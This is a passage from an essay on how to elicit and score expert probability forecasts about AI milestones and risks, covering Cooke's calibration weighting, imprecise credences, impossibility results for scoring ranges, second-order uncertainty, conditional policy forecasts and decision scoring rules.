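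Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense of Non-Frankfurtian Probabilities*, published earlier the same year, defended probabilities for one-off events. On this view, a number is a convenient way to say how likely something seems, and doesn't imply a special method or a lot of information. We can also give more weight to people who have done well on many other one-off questions. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that skill at forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to forecasting extinction, and the tournament's results give them some support. Still, 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, are too few to rule out a modest connection.

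Their argument is strongest against using a figure such as 3% in a cost-benefit calculation as though it were a measured accident rate. It is weaker against treating the figure as a report of opinion. An expert who says 3% may be reporting her credence accurately, and it can matter to a government that many well-informed people are worried, even if nobody can check their numbers. Narayanan later co-authored the LEAP paper, and most of LEAP's questions have answers that someone can eventually check.

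### Testing experts on known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, developed a way to test experts without waiting for their forecasts to resolve. Researchers have used it for hazards such as volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. Alongside the questions of interest, each expert answers about ten *seed questions* from the same field. The researchers know the answers to these, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

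These three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in the long run. If p is the expected share for a bin, s is the share of the N seed answers that fell in it, and the sum runs over the four bins, the test uses

2N × the sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

For a well-calibrated expert, this quantity approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated one would do at least as badly by chance.

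| Expert | Seed answers in each of the four bins | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

Expert C's ranges should have contained nine of the ten answers but contained only four. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that an expert can't score well by giving enormous ranges. The product determines the expert's weight in the combined forecast, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. If their ranges were equally narrow, A would get more than 300 times as much weight as C. LEAP's median, by contrast, gives a confident expert with poor calibration about the same influence as a careful one.

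Ten questions are a small sample, so such large differences in weight can partly reflect luck. The seed questions also have to resemble the questions of interest. For AI, researchers could ask about test results that a lab has measured but not yet published. The answers would show whether an expert's ranges are too narrow for existing AI systems. But doing well on these questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2040, and no similar questions are available for extinction.

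Seed questions don't reveal much about honesty either. The engineer has little reason to exaggerate an obscure test result that the researcher can check within days. She could answer all ten seed questions honestly, earn a high weight, and then say 90% about her own company's milestone.

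## What a single probability leaves out

A lab plans to pick one problem at random from a large set of unpublished research problems and give it to a new AI model. Two experts each say there is a 50% chance that the model will solve it. The specialist has tested similar models for years and is sure that this one can solve exactly half of the set. The newcomer has never looked into the matter and considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely.

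Both experts would name 50 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the model succeeds, and both would get a Brier penalty of 0.25 whatever happened. No other payment based only on the report and the outcome would separate them either. Each expert would value it at half of what it pays for a success plus half of what it pays for a failure, so both would rank all such payments in the same order. Checking their calibration has the same limitation. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) illustrates this with two sets of cases that differ in how uncertain the underlying chances are. The average prediction is one half in both sets, so an ordinary calibration check can't distinguish them.

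The experts differ in what Keynes called the *weight of evidence*, the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability, whichever way that evidence points. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later studied a related property, *resilience*, or how little a probability changes when new evidence arrives. Suppose the lab tries one problem and the model solves it. The specialist still gives the next problem a 50% chance of being solved. The newcomer now thinks high success rates are more likely than low ones and should say 67%.

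Weight and resilience usually go together, but not always. An expert who has studied a model for years may hold a probability of 50% and know that a decisive test result will arrive tomorrow. Her probability rests on a lot of evidence, but the result will move it close to 0% or 100%.

The difference matters to anyone who can wait before deciding. A minister who has only the newcomer's advice could learn a great deal from ten trial problems, but if the specialist is right, she would learn nothing from them.

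### Beliefs that cover a range

The newcomer has a definite probability for every possible success rate, but many people who know little about a question do not. A person has an *imprecise credence* if a range or set of probabilities represents their belief better than one number does. The economist has one, because her comparisons only support a figure between 45% and 70%. She doesn't consider any number in that range more fitting than another, but she doesn't give them equal weight either. If she did, she could average them and get an ordinary credence of 57.5%.

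When a form requires one number, she will supply one, and it will depend on how she chooses from her range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, work out what happens if she judges each possible report by the least favourable probability in her range. Under the Brier score, she reports 50%. Her penalty is then 0.25 whatever happens, while any other report has a higher expected penalty under some probability in her range. She would report the same number for any range that includes 50%, such as 10% to 90%. Someone whose range is 60% to 80% would report 60%, the point in that range closest to 50%.

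Her answer also depends on the scoring rule. Schervish and colleagues give another strictly proper rule, under which the penalty for a report of q is 1 − 3q² + 2q³ if the event happens and 2q³ if it doesn't. The two penalties are equal when q is about 58%, so the same economist, reasoning the same way, would report 58%. Someone with a precise credence of 55% would report 55% under both rules.

If an expert trades when, and only when, every probability in her range favours the trade, a researcher can recover that range from her separate buying and selling prices, here 45 and 70 cents. But a dealer with a credence of exactly 60% might also quote two prices, say 57 and 63 cents, just to make a profit.

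The gap between the economist's buying and selling prices can also reflect fear that the other party knows more. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, the opponent already knows the answer. The economist can be sure of avoiding a loss only by paying nothing for a ticket and demanding the full $1 to sell one. She then looks completely ignorant, even if her credence is precise.

Another way to recover an imprecise credence is to ask an expert for every forecast that would be best according to some probability she accepts. This works even if there are gaps between the probabilities she accepts. Suppose she thinks the chance of a milestone is either 20% or 80%, depending on which theory of AI progress is right, and has no view about which theory to favour. She would list 20% and 80% but not 50%, which is wrong on both theories. Separate buying and selling prices of 20 and 80 cents wouldn't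 show that she rejects 50%. But if she can submit only one forecast for scoring, the score doesn't reward her for listing the other.

### Why no score rewards an honest range

Perhaps a better scoring rule could reward people for reporting their whole range. In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for such reports. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, give a short proof of a similar result. They call a rule proper if reporting your true range does at least as well as any other report, judged by every probability in that range. The proof compares two people:

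1. The first has no idea about the event, so her range is 0% to 100%. This includes 60%, so judged by a probability of 60%, reporting "0% to 100%" must do at least as well as reporting "60%".
2. The second has a credence of exactly 60%. For him, reporting "60%" must do at least as well as reporting "0% to 100%".
3. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score when the probability is 60%, and the same argument applies to every other probability.

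So the second person has no reason to report his credence instead of claiming total ignorance. A proper rule for ranges can't reward one report over another. The expected score for reporting "0% to 100%" is a straight line when plotted against a person's credence, and the proof shows that the expected score of every honest forecaster with a precise credence is on that line. Scoring rules create incentives only when honest forecasters' expected scores form a curve, so here the payment can depend on the outcome but not on the report.

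Asking experts for a range instead of a single probability can still reward misreporting. Suppose an organizer charges $100 times the squared distance between the outcome and the nearer end of the reported range, plus a fee for each percentage point of width. Without the fee, everyone would report 0% to 100% and pay nothing. With a fee of 30 cents a point, an expert who believes the probability is exactly 60% does best by reporting a range of 37.5% to 75%.

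Raising the fee to 50 cents a point stops people with precise credences from inventing ranges, but it also penalizes people whose credences really are ranges. If the economist reports 45% to 70%, she pays $21.50 if the milestone arrives and $32.75 if it doesn't. If she reports 55%, she pays $20.25 or $30.25, so reporting the single number saves her money either way.

These results also raise a problem in philosophy. The philosopher Jim Joyce has argued both that accuracy is what makes credences rational and that sets of probabilities represent beliefs better than single numbers do. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to argue that these claims conflict. Joyce responds by giving up measuring inaccuracy with a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead drop the requirement that someone with a rational belief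 should expect it to be strictly more accurate than every alternative, and allow ties. Miriam Schoenfield has similarly argued that a concern for accuracy can't explain why unspecific evidence should require imprecise credences.

Neither Joyce's solution nor Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's helps an organizer who wants to pay for honesty. A payment is a single number, and if a false report ties with an honest one, the expert has no financial reason to choose the honest one. But the theorems don't show that imprecise credences are unreal, or that people would lie about them if asked without payment.

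### Drawing a point from the range at random

Singh and colleagues get round the impossibility result by adding a decision-maker and a lottery. In a simple version of their method:

1. The economist reports a range.
2. The decision-maker draws a weight between 0 and 1 at random, and uses it to pick a point in the range. A weight of 0.2 picks the point one fifth of the way up.
3. The decision-maker acts on that probability, and the economist receives a share of the resulting payoff.

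Suppose her share is $100 minus $100 times the Brier score of the chosen probability, and every weight is equally likely. If the weight is 0.2, she treats her range of 45% to 70% as a credence of 50% and wants the decision-maker to act on that. If the weight is 0.8, the right number is 65%. Only an honest report gives the right number for every weight. On average, reporting 57.5% would cost her 52 cents, and reporting 45% to 65% would cost her about 8 cents.

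The forecaster must not know the weight in advance. If she knew it would be 0.5, she would do as well by reporting 57.5% as by reporting her whole range. Singh and colleagues simulated a forecaster with a range of 40% to 60% and found that, when the weight was fixed at 0.5, a report of exactly 50% scored as well as the true range. When the decision-maker always assumed the worst, some other ranges also scored as well as the true one.

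The method also requires every weight to have some chance of coming up, and every probability to call for a different action. The second condition fails when a minister can only approve or reject a proposal, because she will often make the same choice at 45% as at 49%. The expert would then lose nothing by confusing the two.

The most demanding condition for the method to reward an honest range is that the economist has to evaluate her own prospects with whatever weight the decision-maker draws at random. Singh and colleagues describe this as helping the forecaster to resolve her indecision. She would still report exactly 50% if she instead judged every report by the least favourable probability in her range, and 57.5% if she always used the midpoint.

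This is an advance on the earlier theorems, though Singh and colleagues accept that those theorems still apply to rules without a lottery. But it isn't ready for a survey of AI experts. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes the closest earlier work on scoring sets of probabilities as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational protocol for finding out the decision-maker's attitude.

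### What a second outcome reveals

The newcomer in the first example has a different problem from the economist's, called *second-order uncertainty*, meaning that he assigns probabilities to different values of the chance itself. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any score based on single outcomes could reward a machine-learning system for reporting such uncertainty honestly. They concluded that no meaningful score seems to do this.

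A scoring rule can reveal more about what an expert believes if it uses two outcomes instead of one. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) considers a regulator who wants to know what a drug company believes about the share of patients its drug helps. If the regulator tests the drug on one patient, it can reward the company for honestly reporting its average estimate of that share, but nothing more. With two patients, it can also reward an honest report of the variance, which measures how spread out the company's estimates are.

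The same method separates the specialist from the newcomer. Suppose the lab picks two problems and asks each expert for the probability that the model solves both. The specialist says 25%, half of a half. The newcomer, who considers all success rates equally likely, says 33%, the average of the squared rate. Subtracting the square of 50% from each answer gives the variance of that expert's beliefs about the success rate. It is zero for the specialist and about 0.083 for the newcomer, a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. If the newcomer copied the specialist's 25%, he would lose 69 cents on average under a $100 Brier payment.

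Two outcomes are enough to show whether an expert claims to know the success rate exactly. More outcomes reveal more of the shape of the expert's beliefs about the rate, but Azrieli and colleagues note that no finite number is enough to elicit the median or most likely rate. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) applies the same principle, collecting several outcomes for each case to calibrate a model's second-order uncertainty.

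Most AI milestones happen only once. A researcher could ask about two famous conjectures, but the two don't share a single unknown success rate. If an expert gives each conjecture a 50% chance of being proved and gives both together a 33% chance, she thinks the outcomes are linked. She may have excellent evidence for that link, such as knowing that both proofs depend on the same new technique, so her answer doesn't show that she is ignorant.

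Forecasts of quantities are easier to work with. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* calls a feature of a distribution *elicitable* if some score makes its true value the best report. The average is elicitable because reporting it minimizes expected squared error. The variance isn't elicitable on its own. Suppose one expert is certain that people will use AI in 10% of work hours, and another is certain that the figure will be 30%. Both have a variance of zero, so a score that elicited the variance would make "zero" the best report for each of them. A third expert thinks the two figures equally likely. Her expected score for any report is the average of theirs, so "zero" is the best report for her too, even though her variance is 100.

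The organizer can solve this by asking her to forecast the square of the figure as well as the figure itself, and scoring both answers by squared error. She should say 20 for the figure and 500 for the square, which gives a variance of 500 − 20² = 100. This doesn't work for a single yes-or-no event, because the outcome is 1 or 0 and squaring either leaves it unchanged. Asking for the square would produce the same 50% again.

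### The chance given a policy and the effect of a policy

Suppose an expert gives a serious AI accident a 10% chance. A minister considering a licensing law needs to know how much the law would change that figure. The difference between two *conditional forecasts*, one assuming that the law passes and one assuming that it doesn't, can be a very misleading estimate of the law's effect. Karger and colleagues explain why, using the example of a mask mandate during the Covid pandemic. A forecaster may be convinced that a mandate saves lives and still predict more deaths if there is one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

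Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Here, a mandate cuts deaths by a tenth however bad the epidemic is.

| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a mandate | 80% | 20% |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 90,000 |
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 100,000 |

If a mandate passes, the epidemic is 80% likely to be severe, so the forecaster expects 306,000 deaths. If no mandate passes, it is only 20% likely to be severe, and she expects 160,000. The difference makes the mandate appear to kill 146,000 people, although she believes it would save 25,000 on average. Similarly, governments may regulate AI most strictly after an alarming accident. An expert could therefore sincerely give a higher chance of catastrophe with strict laws than without them, even if she thinks the laws reduce the risk.

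Karger and colleagues recommend asking what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same for the moment. In the example, the forecaster would say 225,000 deaths. They compare this with an ordinary forecast, but acknowledge in a footnote that the ordinary forecast already includes some chance of the policy. In the example, the ordinary forecast would be 233,000, so the mandate would appear to save only 8,000 lives. They suggest also asking for a forecast that assumes no immediate action. If the government had only this one chance to act, that forecast would be 250,000, which gives the correct difference of 25,000.

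These questions measure the right thing, but no outcome can fully test the answers, because at least one of the two futures never happens. Organizers usually cancel a conditional question if its condition isn't met, which weakens the incentive to answer honestly. If a policy has a 1% chance of passing, an expert offered a $100 Brier payment loses 1 cent on average by misreporting a conditional probability by ten points. Partly for this reason, Karger and colleagues scored forecasters against each other's forecasts in their study of Covid policies.

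A more serious problem arises when the expert's advice decides which option someone chooses, because a scoring rule can reward her for recommending the worse one. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results. Suppose a funder is choosing between a research project with a 50% chance of success and one that is sure to fail. The funder follows the expert's recommendation and pays her $100 minus $100 times the Brier score of her forecast. She expects $75 if she recommends the first project and $100 if she recommends the second, because she can predict its failure with certainty.

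The funder can solve this by giving her a share in the project's success. For example, it could offer her 100 tickets that each pay $1 if the chosen project succeeds, at prices from 0.5 to 99.5 cents. If she recommends the better project, she buys the 50 tickets that cost less than 50 cents and expects to make $12.50. If she recommends the hopeless one, she buys no tickets and makes nothing. The tickets again combine a Brier penalty with a bonus for success, but here the bonus matters because it makes her want the project to succeed.

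Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, apart from some degenerate cases, every payment that never rewards bad advice works by giving or selling the expert such shares. They also prove that such a payment can strictly reward honesty only about the value she expects from the recommended action, measured by what the client cares about. Suppose one plan is sure to yield 50, while another has an even chance of yielding 0 or 100. Both are worth 50 on average, so no such payment can give her a reason to say which kind of plan she is recommending, even if 0 stands for a catastrophe.

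Her opinion of the rejected project also goes untested. If the client sometimes chose at random, every option would have some chance of being tested, but Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the client won't do this. Few governments seem likely to choose AI laws at random.

### Written reasons and further questions

Two experts can agree on a probability for different reasons. Suppose both give a milestone a 50% chance by 2030. One thinks the milestone depends on the supply of computer chips, and would say 90% if supply keeps growing and 10% if it doesn't. The other thinks researchers already have enough chips and lack only a good idea. If a trade war cuts the supply of chips, the first expert should drop to 10%, but the second can stay at 50%.

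LEAP collects written reasons partly to learn about such differences. Murphy and colleagues report that participants wrote 1.7 million words, including more than 460,000 by experts. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words. Superforecasters tended to write more, and 47% of their explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

An expert can mention chips in ninety-two words, but probably can't explain how much the forecast depends on them. The institute judges reasons separately from accuracy. For forecasts without outcomes, Karger and colleagues suggest that outside judges could rate the creativity, logic and factual accuracy of explanations. Rating explanations encourages people to think, but an expert may still choose 50% by instinct and then write a good paragraph to justify it.

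Researchers can recover some of the missing information by asking for more probabilities. Two more questions would have revealed the first expert's view about chips, which consists largely of the figures 90% and 10%. More questions would help with several of the other omissions too. Researchers can ask how widely a quantity might vary, or how likely a model is to solve two problems instead of one. If a condition is likely to be met, they can ask for a conditional forecast and score it.

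But the number of questions grows quickly. A milestone that depends on five yes-or-no factors would need 32 questions, one for each combination, and ten factors would need 1,024. LEAP's experts take about eight minutes per question, so 32 questions would take them more than four hours. Only one combination will actually occur, so the organizers could score only one of the 32 answers.

Asking more questions is also of limited use when an expert's credences are imprecise. If she has no settled probability for a milestone, she is unlikely to have 32 settled conditional ones, and she will have to invent them to complete the form. Asking for a range is better, but the ends of the range can be vague too. The economist may not know whether her range starts at 42% or 45%.

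To learn about resilience, researchers could ask experts how much they expect a month of study to change their forecasts, without scoring the answer, and then repeat the original question later. LEAP already repeats some of its questions. If the experts who called their forecasts shaky changed them more than the others did, their answers about resilience would have been useful. The comparison would have to account for how closely each expert followed the news, because someone who read nothing for a year might repeat a forecast of 50%, just as the specialist would.
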